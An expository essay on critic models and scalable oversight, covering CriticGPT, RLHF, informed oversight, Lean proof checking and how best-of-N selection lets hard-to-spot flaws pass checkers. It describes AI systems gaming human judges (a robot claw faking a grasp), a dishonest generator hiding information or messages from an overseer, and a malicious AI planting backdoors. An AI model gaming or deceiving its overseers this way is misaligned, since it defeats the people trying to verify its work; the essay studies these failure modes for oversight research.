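# Why critic models struggle to help humans judge solutions selected from many samples

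## What a critic model does for a human judge

A critic model is a language model that reads another model's work and explains in plain language what is wrong with it. This helps a human judge evaluate work that would be too hard to evaluate alone, but the judge still makes the decision. AI developers want this help because they use human judgments to train their models, which now produce code, proofs and long reports that few people can check on their own.

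OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which introduced the code critic CriticGPT, contains a small example. The task is to write a Python function that takes a file path and opens the file only if it is inside a directory named `/safedir`. ChatGPT's solution converts both the path and `/safedir` to their full forms, then raises an error unless the first string starts with the second.

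A reviewer in a hurry would pass this. The comments match the code, and the obvious trials come out right: `/safedir/notes.txt` opens and `/etc/passwd` does not. But `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` also starts with the characters `/safedir`, and it lies in a different directory. The function opens it anyway. CriticGPT's critique quotes the line with the `startswith()` test, calls the test insecure, and gives two ways round it: directories with similar names, and symbolic links, which are entries in one directory that lead to a file somewhere else. It recommends `os.path.commonpath`, which compares paths folder by folder. (That call would stop the similar names and do nothing about the links, so the reviewer still has some thinking to do.)

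Professional programmers have also missed this mistake. *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a `startsWith` comparison in the path check of a tool Anthropic published to give AI models access to files. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), the entry for that flaw in a public vulnerability database, rates its severity as high and recommends upgrading.

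### Why a missed flaw matters in training

Catching the bug matters beyond one function, because developers train models on verdicts like the reviewer's. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked it out on simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of video clips of the model's behaviour, each a second or two long, and marked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices. The first model then changed its behaviour to raise the reward that the second network predicted, which produced new clips to compare. If r_A and r_B are the predicted rewards summed over clips A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

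P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Equal rewards give 50%, and a reward 2 points higher for A gives about 88%. Chat models go through much the same loop with written answers instead of clips. OpenAI's "AI trainers" compare ChatGPT's responses with each other.

This loop's only information about an answer's quality is which answer a person preferred. Christiano and colleagues allow for some human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Random errors add noise but tend to average out. A reviewer who approves every `startswith()` check errs in the same direction each time, so averaging doesn't remove the error. The reward model then learns to score the insecure function as highly as the secure one, or higher if it is shorter, and the model being trained shifts towards writing the insecure one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models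 for assisting human evaluators*, warn that a model may in this way learn solutions that "look good to the evaluator but are systematically flawed".

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, describes an early case in which researchers tried to teach a robot claw to grasp objects by having people judge video of its attempts. The judges saw the scene from a single camera, and the robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be holding the object. The robot didn't need to intend to deceive anyone, because the judges rewarded what looked like a grasp and training produced that appearance. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding visual cues that let the judges estimate depth. A critic should help people judge code in roughly the same way, by giving them information they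 can use to tell whether the code is correct or only looks correct.

As ChatGPT becomes more accurate, OpenAI notes, its mistakes become more subtle, and trainers find it harder to compare two of its answers. *Scalable oversight* is the field that works on this problem. It aims to let people reliably supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on critics, defined it in his interview with Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, as a portfolio of techniques that use AI to help humans evaluate difficult tasks. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) frames the problem more broadly, with either a human or a smaller model as the weak supervisor.

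Critics are one of several techniques that stretch a limited supply of human attention. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) lists others, including written principles from which a model generates training data and rubrics that guide a model's grading. A model can also criticise its own answer in order to improve it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this self-correction from scalable oversight, which aims to help a judge assess the answer correctly.

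### The terms

A *sample* is one output from a model for a given problem. A language model chooses each piece of text partly at random, so two requests for the `/safedir` function will usually produce two different functions, perhaps one using `startswith()` and the other using `commonpath`. The *generator* is the model that produces the solutions, here ChatGPT.

The *critic* takes the problem and a solution and returns critiques, which are plain-language statements of what is wrong. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted piece of the code. A *discriminator* takes the same input and returns only a score. Saunders and colleagues, who trained critics for summaries of short texts, obtained such a score by asking the model whether an answer contained flaws and dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". From a score of 0.9 on the `/safedir` function,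 a reviewer would learn that the code is probably flawed, but not that they should check the `startswith()` line.

A *checker* is whatever accepts or rejects a solution. It can be a person working alone, a person with a critic, a model, or a test suite that tries three file paths. In *assisted evaluation*, a human judges a solution with the help of the critic's critiques. For example, the reviewer reads the function and the critic's comment on `startswith()`, tries `/safedir_old/passwords.txt`, and rejects the function.

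*Best-of-N* means drawing N samples and keeping the one the checker scores highest. With N = 16, the generator writes sixteen versions of the function, and fifteen are discarded.

### The assumption behind the method

Assisted evaluation helps only if it is easier to confirm a flaw that someone has pointed out than to find it. Saunders and colleagues state the key assumption that evaluating the help must be simpler than evaluating the original work, and they illustrate it with a bug in code. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this hope in almost the same terms. In the `/safedir` case, a reviewer looking for the bug has to go through the function line by line, think of how each line could fail, and happen upon directories with similar names, but can confirm the bug by comparing two strings once it has been pointed out.

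This is a narrower claim than the familiar one that judging work is easier than doing it. It would be useful even where judging is very hard, provided the judging can be split into objections that a person can settle one at a time. The judge must also be able to reject objections that are wrong. If a critic wrongly claims that the function fails on any path with a space in it, the judge can refute that with a minute's testing. But if the critic claims that some rarely used library behaves badly when two programs call it at once, many reviewers could neither confirm nor refute it and would have to guess. Saunders and colleagues concede that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

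Even with honest critiques and a competent judge, a critic gives stronger evidence against a solution than for it. One confirmed flaw is enough to reject a solution. If the critic finds no flaw, or raises only objections that the judge dismisses, the solution may be sound or the critic may have missed the flaw. How much this should reassure the judge depends on the *detection rate*, the chance that one critique of a flawed solution names the flaw.

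Two larger proposals build on the same assumption. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, which the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) summarises. People train a first model on their own unaided feedback, use it to help them judge a second model on harder tasks, and continue in this way. The simplest assistant of this kind is a critic. In debate, two models take turns making statements to a human judge, who picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (2018) bases this scheme on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

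### The difficulty, in use and in training

The discussion so far has assumed that the judge reviews a single sample with the generator's usual flaws. In practice, the solution is often selected from many samples, because running a generator again takes little compute and a developer can send only the best sample to the judge.

Suppose the generator writes a hundred versions of the `/safedir` function and we use a small test suite to select one. The tests try a file inside the directory and a few outside it, such as `/etc/passwd`. Any version that opens `/etc/passwd` fails, but a version with the `startswith()` bug passes because no test tries a directory with a similar name. The selected function is more likely to be correct than a random sample. But the tests have removed the crude errors, which the judge would have caught anyway, so any flaw that remains is one the tests miss.

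How much this hurts the critic depends on how far the critic and the tests miss the same flaws. A critic that is good at spotting insecure path handling stays nearly as useful when three simple tests picked the solution. If the critic or a similar model did the picking, most of the samples with flaws it could name have already been rejected, so another critique adds little. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay defending OpenAI's plans that relies heavily on evaluation being easier than generation, grants that adversarial inputs may be much harder to evaluate. Picking from many samples can have a similar effect without an adversary, because it keeps whatever the checker doesn't object to.

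The two sides also have very different *inference budgets*, meaning the compute a model uses on one task when someone runs it, often counted in tokens (words or fragments of words). Generating a hundred versions of the function takes about a hundred times as many tokens as generating one. The critic usually reads only the selected version and writes a few comments.

Whoever builds the critic has to do the same search to train it. A critic learns to name flaws by practising on flawed solutions, and for difficult flaws it needs *hard-to-distinguish samples*, flawed solutions that the checker can barely tell from good ones. The generator's ordinary output is a poor source of them. McAleese and colleagues point out that many ordinary answers contain no serious flaw, so a critic learns little from them. They add that the people who grade the practice critiques may be unable to verify an obscure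 claim or notice that a critique missed something important. They therefore paid programmers to insert bugs by hand.

A developer who wants errors that a model really makes has to keep sampling until a flawed solution gets past the checker. An expert must then pick it out from the good solutions that also passed, because the checker has already missed the flaw. If one sample in 500 were both flawed and convincing, collecting 2,000 such solutions for training would take a million samples, and the developer would also have to pay the experts. The critic therefore sees few of these solutions in training, and it trains mostly on flaws that are easier to spot than those in the solutions a long search will later select.

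## When checking a solution costs less than producing it, and when it costs more

The hope behind critics is based on the broader claim that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argues that if this claim is true, a human with AI assistance has an advantage over an AI generator of similar ability. He cites evidence from several fields, including complexity theory and football.

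### Problems with a quick check

Complexity theory offers the clearest example of checking being easier than solving. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here, "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Leike notes that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. If so, some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find.

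Satisfiability is the standard example. Take the formula

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C) and (A or C).

The question is whether some choice of true and false for A, B and C makes all four brackets true. Someone who answers yes can give "A true, B false, C true" as proof, and a reader can confirm it by checking each bracket once. Finding that choice takes longer, because three variables allow eight combinations and only this one works. A formula with 100 variables allows about 10^30 combinations, yet checking one of them still takes only one pass through the formula. Solvers used in practice skip most of the combinations, but few computer scientists expect any method to be quick on every formula.

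Adding a fifth bracket, (not A or B), rules out the only combination that worked, so the answer changes to no. No single combination of values can prove this answer. One could list all eight combinations and show where each fails, and a larger formula might have a shorter proof than such a list, but computer scientists expect that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof.

A claim that code is secure resembles this "no", because it means that no input makes the code misbehave. In the earlier example, the path `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` was a certificate that the function was insecure, but no single path could have certified that it was secure. The analogy with NP therefore supports Leike's claim much better for a critic that points to a flaw than for a judge who has to accept a solution, although the claim covers both.

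### Twelve hours against a thousand

Most of Leike's other examples are informal. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare two phones they could never build. He mentions nutritional supplements as an exception. They often lack the benefits or even the ingredients their sellers advertise, and a buyer without a laboratory can't tell. By contrast, phone buyers learn most of what they care about by using the phone.

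Academic research is closer to the work that Leike wants AI to do. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while its four reviews take three hours each, or 12 hours in total. When separate NeurIPS committees judged the same papers in an experiment, they agreed on whether to accept or reject 77% of them. For papers rated highly enough for a talk or a spotlight, Leike puts agreement on acceptance at 94%. He considers this remarkable given that reviewing takes about one-eightieth as long as writing.

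If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the two would still agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), so the reviews contain real information, but less than the 77% agreement suggests. The committees can also agree and both be wrong. Suppose each committee is right with probability a and their mistakes are independent. They then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², and 77% agreement corresponds to an a of about 0.87. But reviewers with three hours seldom rerun an experiment, so two committees can easily miss the same faulty result, and every such shared mistake counts as agreement.

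Leike concludes only that evaluation is easier than generation for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and the committee's verdict defines success at that task. He adds that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a human who solved the alignment problem would be unable to convince anyone else. That seems right, but it is a reason to want evaluation to be easier and gives little evidence that it is.

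His judges are also people, whereas a critic is a model. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging is easier than answering for models too. Each model answered a question several times, then saw all its answers and chose the best. If judging were easier, the chosen answer should have scored higher than one picked at random. In 54 of 56 tests, on school mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions, the researchers found no statistically significant gain. Adding worked examples of step-by-step reasoning to the prompt didn't change this.

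The trivia result is unsurprising. A model that can't recall which state was the last to do something will also struggle to pick that state from a list, because the answer "Utah" comes with nothing to check. The mathematics result is harder to explain, though the test had limited room to show a gain. The researchers sampled answers that the model was already likely to give, and choosing between answers can't help when they all agree. The models, which included GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-3, are also old, and the strongest ones tended to choose slightly better than chance. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that any model can judge what it can write, but it is weak evidence about current critics.

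### When the generator knows more than the checker

Leike himself gives exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than deciding whether a given squiggle is your signature. Anyone can encrypt or hash a picture of a dog (a hash function scrambles data into a short string), but it is very difficult to tell whether a given string of bits came from such a picture. He also gives two examples for his caveat about adversarial inputs. Go programs that play far better than any human lose to simple tricks. A malicious AI system could also plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer of the training code would miss this unless they knew such an attack exists.

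Checking is also harder when the reviewer may not run the code. In the `/safedir` case, a doubtful reviewer could try a path and see what happened. If the code might contain a trojan or break out of its sandbox, running it is dangerous, so the reviewer has to rely on reading it. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide whether a program has a given behaviour. Leike suggests that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

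In the signature and hash examples, the generator has information that is missing from the finished product. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment and mathematics, treats this as a general problem. An overseer rewards a generator for its outputs and wants each reward to match the output's true value, as well as the generator can estimate it. Otherwise the generator could produce an output that it estimates to be worse than its score. Making the overseer smarter isn't enough to prevent this, because the generator may have reached its output through reasoning that the overseer never did.

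One of the article's examples is a partly completed Sudoku, which counts as good if someone could extend it to a full solution. A four-by-four version, with the digits 1 to 4 in every row, column and two-by-two box, shows the difficulty. Suppose the generator writes 1 and 2 at the start of the top row and 3 at the end of the second row. No digit repeats, but nobody can complete the grid, because the top row still needs a 3 and both of its empty squares are in the box that already has one. An overseer would notice this immediately in a small grid, but in an enormous one it would have to search for a completion. It may be able to solve the original puzzle, but if the puzzle has many solutions, its own will probably not match the generator's entries. The generator solved the whole grid before handing over part of it, so it already has a completion.

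The other example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. A common one is SHA-256, which turns any input into 256 bits. An output counts as good if it is the SHA-256 value of some input that begins with 111. The generator picks the rest of the input at random, say 128 bits of it, computes the value and gives the overseer only that value, which looks like noise. No published method of finding the input does much better than guessing, and trying all 2^128 possibilities at a trillion a second would take about 10^19 years. An overseer a million times faster would still need 10^13 years. Being smarter helps very little when the missing information is a random choice that the generator made and discarded.

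Showing the overseer the generator's reasoning would solve this, but the article points out that the overseer would then need to understand how the generator reasons.

Paul Christiano notes in a comment on the article that the generator can justify its output in both of these examples. It can provide the completed Sudoku, which the overseer checks row by row, or the input to SHA-256, which the overseer runs through the function once. An overseer that rewards only justified outputs has no further problem.

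Checking is harder if the hash example is reversed, so that a string is good if it is *not* the SHA-256 value of any short input beginning with 111. An honest generator can toss a coin 256 times and write down the results, but the resulting string doesn't show whether the tosses took place. A dishonest generator can compute the string from a short input beginning with 111 and keep the input secret. Revealing that input would prove the string bad, but there is no comparable evidence that would prove a string good. The article gives a more natural example, in which cat pictures must not contain hidden messages. If the overseer can't tell which pictures contain one, it has to give them all the same score, so the generator has no reason to leave the messages out.

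Christiano expects realistic tasks to have plenty of arguments on both sides, and asks how to draw out the negative ones. One answer is to use a critic. He warns that rewarding the generator itself for informative arguments would lead it to choose outputs that leave a lot to be said about them. A separate critic avoids this problem because it doesn't choose the output, but it also lacks the generator's private information. It would be as helpless as the overseer with the dishonest string. Even when the output contains the flaw, as in a long argument with a hidden error, finding it may take too much work.

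### Proofs that a computer can check

A theorem about all whole numbers covers infinitely many cases, so, like a claim of security for every possible input, it can't be checked by trying them all. But a mathematical proof covers every case, and a reader can check it one step at a time. A computer can check the proof if it is written in a formal language. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), Lean is the most popular such language among mathematicians, and AI has now made it practical for them to verify their own papers in it. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", the fact that no researcher can personally verify every result.

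That bottleneck became much tighter on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. An unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems*, 2026), and most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the compute for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer very roughly convert this to $100 to $1,000 in *On mass-produced math* (2026). The cost per result was similar for an earlier batch of ten solutions, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes as roughly $2,000 in total in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

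At these prices, Leike's comparison of 1,000 hours with 12 no longer holds. Twelve hours of an expert's time costs $1,200 at $100 an hour, and a long mathematics paper may need far more than 12 hours. Counting failed attempts at the same rate would make each result about eleven times as expensive to produce, so producing and checking a result now cost similar amounts. Checking all 722 manuscripts at 12 hours each would keep one person busy for more than four years. Checking a proof may still take less ingenuity than finding one, yet cost as much or more, because checking takes human hours and finding takes compute.

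OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after their release because a sign error invalidated the argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics. These numbers are low for so large a release, but they include only errors found within four days.

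Lean catches errors such as a wrong sign. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn papers did not. When the code is complete, a human can have very little left to check. One manuscript proves in 199 pages that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement of the theorem is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library. A mathematician who reads Lean can check those nine lines and leave the proof to the computer.

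Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if it follows from the stated definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. If the kernel has no bugs, its false acceptance rate is zero, unlike that of any human reviewer or critic, so a proof it accepts on the model's ten-thousandth attempt is as trustworthy as one it accepts on the first.

However, the kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. According to the Lean reference manual, trusting a result requires believing that the formal statement corresponds to its intended meaning. Xena gives the example of a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. The statement looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number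 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake is fairly harmless, because the statement is false and no proof of it will pass. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is worse. Suppose someone tried to exclude the zeros by requiring all three numbers to be positive, but accidentally also required c to be no larger than a. The result would be true, provable in a line or two, and worthless. A model that writes both the statement and the proof can make this kind of mistake when it searches for anything that passes the kernel. AxiomProver, a system from the start-up Axiom, works in roughly that way. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers give it a problem in ordinary language, the model translates the problem into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies each step. A human then needs to examine the translation.

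Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary from the middle of the paper.

Even a reader who knows what to look for may have a lot to read. Axiom has also announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Xena reports that the file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Xena's author has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups carefully. Xena considers Axiom's proof the best evidence that the statement is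 correct. This is reasonable, because the theorem is so specific that a random error in a definition would probably make it false. But it means trusting the statement because of the proof, when a human check of the statement was supposed to be enough to trust the proof. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) welcomes large-scale formalisation in principle but warns that a badly done effort would probably do lasting damage.

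The remaining checks are more mechanical. Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists checking that the code compiles, that the build includes the file with the main theorem, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, since an extra axiom could simply assume the result. Compiling can require a lot of memory and computing power. The Xena post describes running out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean's kernel can also be wrong, and has had at least one bug that undermined its guarantee. Slides from Lean (2026) list several independent kernels, written in different programming languages, that can check the same proof again.

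Formal proof can also work outside mathematics, though deciding what to prove is harder there. The same slides describe how an AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, provided that the file fits the size limit. The theorem covers every file within that limit, which no amount of testing could do. But it would also hold for a compressor that returned each file unchanged, so someone still has to check that the program makes files smaller.

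A developer could likewise ask for a proof that the `/safedir` function never opens a file outside that directory. No version with the `startswith()` bug would pass. But the proof would need a formal description of how a file system works, and if that description left out symbolic links, the kernel would accept a function that follows a link out of `/safedir`.

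## How choosing among many samples favours the errors a checker misses

Unlike a bug-free proof checker, human reviewers, critics and test suites all accept some share of the flawed solutions they check. This share is their *false acceptance rate*, and how low it needs to be depends on how often the generator gets the problem right.

If a generator solves a problem 1% of the time, 1,000 samples will contain about 10 correct solutions and 990 flawed ones. A checker that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 5% of flawed ones will pass about 9 correct solutions and 50 flawed ones, so only about 15% of the solutions that pass are correct. If the generator solves the problem half the time, the same checker will pass about 450 correct solutions and 25 flawed ones, so about 95% of those that pass are correct.

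In general, let p be the generator's success rate, a the share of correct solutions that the checker accepts, and f the false acceptance rate. A sample is correct and accepted with probability pa, and flawed and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Therefore

share of accepted solutions that are correct = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f).

The same formula is simpler in terms of odds. The checker's acceptance of a solution multiplies the odds that it is correct by a/f, which is 18 here. Even odds become 18 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 18 to 99.

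A good critic lowers f. If it cuts f from 5% to 1%, about ten of the 990 flawed solutions pass instead of 50, and the share of accepted solutions that are correct rises from 15% to 48%. An accepted solution is then still slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Getting to 95% on this problem would take a false acceptance rate of about 0.05%, a hundred times lower than the original. Accepting more of the correct solutions helps much less. With f still at 5%, raising a from 90% to 100% only increases the share that are correct from 15% to 17%.

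### Sampling until something passes

If a developer draws samples until one passes, the one that passes is a random draw from the solutions the checker would accept. It is correct 15% of the time, however many samples were rejected before it, so being willing to draw more samples only improves the developer's chance of having something to submit.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this. If s = pa + (1 − p)f is the chance that any one sample passes, and the developer draws N samples and picks at random among those that pass, the chance of ending up with a correct solution is

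(pa/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and the second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one solution. In the example, the chance of ending up with a correct, accepted solution is 0.9% with one sample, 7% with ten and 15.3% with a hundred. It never exceeds 15.4%, however many samples are drawn. Meanwhile *coverage*, the chance that at least one sample is correct, reaches 63% at a hundred samples and more than 99.99% at a thousand, but the checker can't tell the correct solutions from the incorrect ones it also accepts.

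Small searches are much safer. Iyengar proves that false acceptances lower the chance of success by at most N times f compared with a checker that makes none, where N is the number of samples and f is the false acceptance rate. With ten samples and a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, the chance of success therefore falls by at most one percentage point. False acceptances become a problem as N approaches 1/f.

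So far we have assumed that every problem has the same p, but real problems differ a lot. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, old model, solved the average problem in a sample of 128 from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have given 96% coverage. Iyengar puts the actual figure at 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

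When problems differ in difficulty, a solution that first passes after many attempts is more likely to be wrong than one that passes early. Suppose half of a developer's problems have p = 50% and half have p = 1%, with the same checker as before. The table shows the results by the attempt on which a solution first passes.

| First pass on attempt | Share that are easy problems | Share of passing solutions that are correct |
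|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 86% |
| 6 | 30% | 40% |
| 11 | 2% | 17% |

By the eleventh attempt, nearly all the easy problems have dropped out, and when the checker passes a solution to one of the remaining problems, it is usually wrong. This happens even though the checker is no worse than it was on the first attempt.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in short Python exercises. They resampled until a solution passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on it. In one exercise, the program has to return only the positive numbers in a list. One solution that passed also turned decimals into whole numbers, which the ordinary tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. The more attempts a model needed, the larger the share of passing solutions that failed the hidden tests.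 The researchers attribute this to the easy exercises dropping out early, but they couldn't say why the share rose much more slowly for some models than for others.

They also considered the harm done by mistakes. If a flawed solution does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even ignoring the cost of compute. When the harm was large enough, it was best to make no attempts at all. They also found that some weaker models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many samples were drawn. These models are all old, but the ceiling depends only on p, a and f, so it also applies to newer models on problems they rarely solve.

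On three coding benchmarks, Iyengar found that the false acceptance rate f rises with the generator's ability, so a stronger model's mistakes are more likely to pass. The share of accepted solutions that are correct can still improve. If p goes from 10% to 50% while f doubles from 5% to 10%, that share rises from 67% to 90%. For checkers that give a score, Iyengar attributes the rise in f to where the acceptance threshold is set. A developer can adjust that threshold for each generator, but a test suite has no such threshold to adjust.

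In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts regrade mathematical solutions that an automatic verifier had passed. The experts judged 28% of these solutions to be flawed on problems where the generator needed two attempts before one passed, 35% where it needed three or four, and 49% where it needed five to eight. The paper's main concern is lucky guesses, in which a broken argument reaches the right final answer.

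The researchers then asked two language models to do the same regrading. On the problems that took five to eight attempts, one model judged 24% of the solutions to be flawed and the other 13%. Even if every flaw they reported was real, the better model missed half of the flaws the experts found, and the other missed about three-quarters. Neither model was built specifically as a critic, and human experts also disagree with each other. Still, a developer who relied on these models to measure the problem would have underestimated it by a factor of two to four.

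### Which flaws get through

The formula treats f as a single number, but some flaws are much easier to spot than others. Filtering removes the easy ones first.

Suppose that a critic's detection rate is 0.3 for 90% of flawed samples and 0.01 for the other 10%. On a random flawed sample, one critique names the flaw 27% of the time. Now let the critic write eight critiques of each sample, and let the developer discard any sample in which one of them names the flaw. If the critiques are independent given the kind of flaw, the chance of surviving all eight is 0.7^8, or about 6%, for the easy kind and 0.99^8, or about 92%, for the hard kind. Out of 1,000 flawed samples:

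- 900 had an easy flaw, and about 52 survive.
- 100 had a hard flaw, and about 92 survive.

After eight critiques, about 14% of the flawed samples are left, and 64% of those have a hard-to-catch flaw, up from 10% at the start. A ninth critique catches only 11% of the remaining flawed samples because the earlier critiques have removed most of those with easier flaws, even though the critic itself is unchanged.

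The average detection rate doesn't show this. If every flaw had a detection rate of 0.27, eight critiques would miss the flaw in 8% of the flawed samples, and sixteen would miss it in 0.6%. With the mixture, sixteen critiques miss it in 9%. Almost all of those samples have the hard kind of flaw, which takes an average of a hundred critiques to name.

In assisted evaluation, a human may see a solution only after such a filter. Suppose the generator succeeds 1% of the time and the filter never rejects a correct solution. After eight critiques, 6.5% of the remaining solutions are correct. The human then reads one of them with a ninth critique and rejects it if the critique names a real flaw. Of the solutions the human accepts, 7.3% are correct. Someone who had tested the critic on ordinary flawed samples would have expected it to help far more.

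Repeated checking catches more flawed solutions if the checker's errors are random, but not if it misses the same flaws every time. Suppose two checkers each accept 30% of flawed solutions, so a single round of testing can't distinguish them. The first has a 30% chance of accepting any flawed solution on each check, so only 2.7% pass three independent checks. The second misses every flaw involving symbolic links and catches all others. If symbolic links cause the flaws in 30% of the flawed solutions, that 30% will pass however many times the checker is run.

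Most real checkers fall in between. Iyengar models this by giving each solution its own probability of acceptance, which stays the same from one check to the next. The spread of these probabilities determines how much repeated checking can help. In data on eight language models judging answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight. Independent judges would agree this often only if each accepted wrong answers very often.

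Adding judges to a majority vote can make accepted solutions less likely to be correct. Suppose half of the solutions are correct, and each judge accepts a correct solution 90% of the time and a flawed one 60% of the time. With one judge, 60% of accepted solutions are correct. A majority of nine judges accepts nearly every correct solution, but it also accepts 73% of the flawed ones, because most judges are wrong about each of them and voting amplifies the majority view. The share of accepted solutions that are correct falls to 58%. According to Iyengar, a vote hurts exactly when it raises false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. The language-model judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

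This problem doesn't arise when a critic's objections go to a human. The human can reject a solution because of a single confirmed flaw, so additional critiques may fail to lower f but can't raise it, as long as the human judges each objection correctly.

Critics share a generator's blind spots partly because they follow its reasoning too closely. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepCritic* that the critics they examined often restated each step of a mathematical solution and approved it without trying another method. They trained a critic to check steps from several angles, and it identified errors better on several benchmarks.

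The example chosen to show how a trained critic differs from an ordinary one asks for the least sum of four consecutive positive even numbers that is a perfect square, y². The solution correctly claims that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The ordinary critic repeats this claim and calls it correct. The trained critic examines it at length but does not account for the numbers being even, and rejects it. The reference answer also marks the claim as an error. To see that the claim is true, let x be the smallest number, so the sum is 4(x + 3). Since x is even, x + 3 is odd, so y is twice an odd number, and adding or subtracting 2 gives a multiple of 4. The least sum is 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, where y is 6 and y − 2 and y + 2 are 4 and 8.

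The reference answer may penalise the step for its thin justification, and one bad example doesn't invalidate the benchmark results. But the example shows that agreement between a critic and a label can be weak evidence that they are right, if both can make the same mistake.

The obvious remedy is to use checkers that fail in different ways. To find out whether two checkers do, someone has to count how many of the flawed solutions that get past one also get past the other. Iyengar proposes taking measurements of this kind on a small pilot with known answers before deciding how to allocate compute. On new problems, the resulting plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. But developers lack known answers for the problems where people most need critics.

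### Keeping the highest score

Best-of-N keeps the sample with the highest score instead of any sample that passes. If the checker only accepts or rejects samples, this changes little, because all the accepted samples tie and the developer has to pick one at random. With a finer score, the result depends on the highest-scoring samples, which may differ from those that merely score well.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a verifier to score solutions to school mathematics problems and kept the highest-scoring solution to each problem. Accuracy rose as they increased the number of samples per problem to 400, then began to fall. They suggested that a larger set of samples eventually includes wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. In practice they used 100 samples, which gave most of the benefit.

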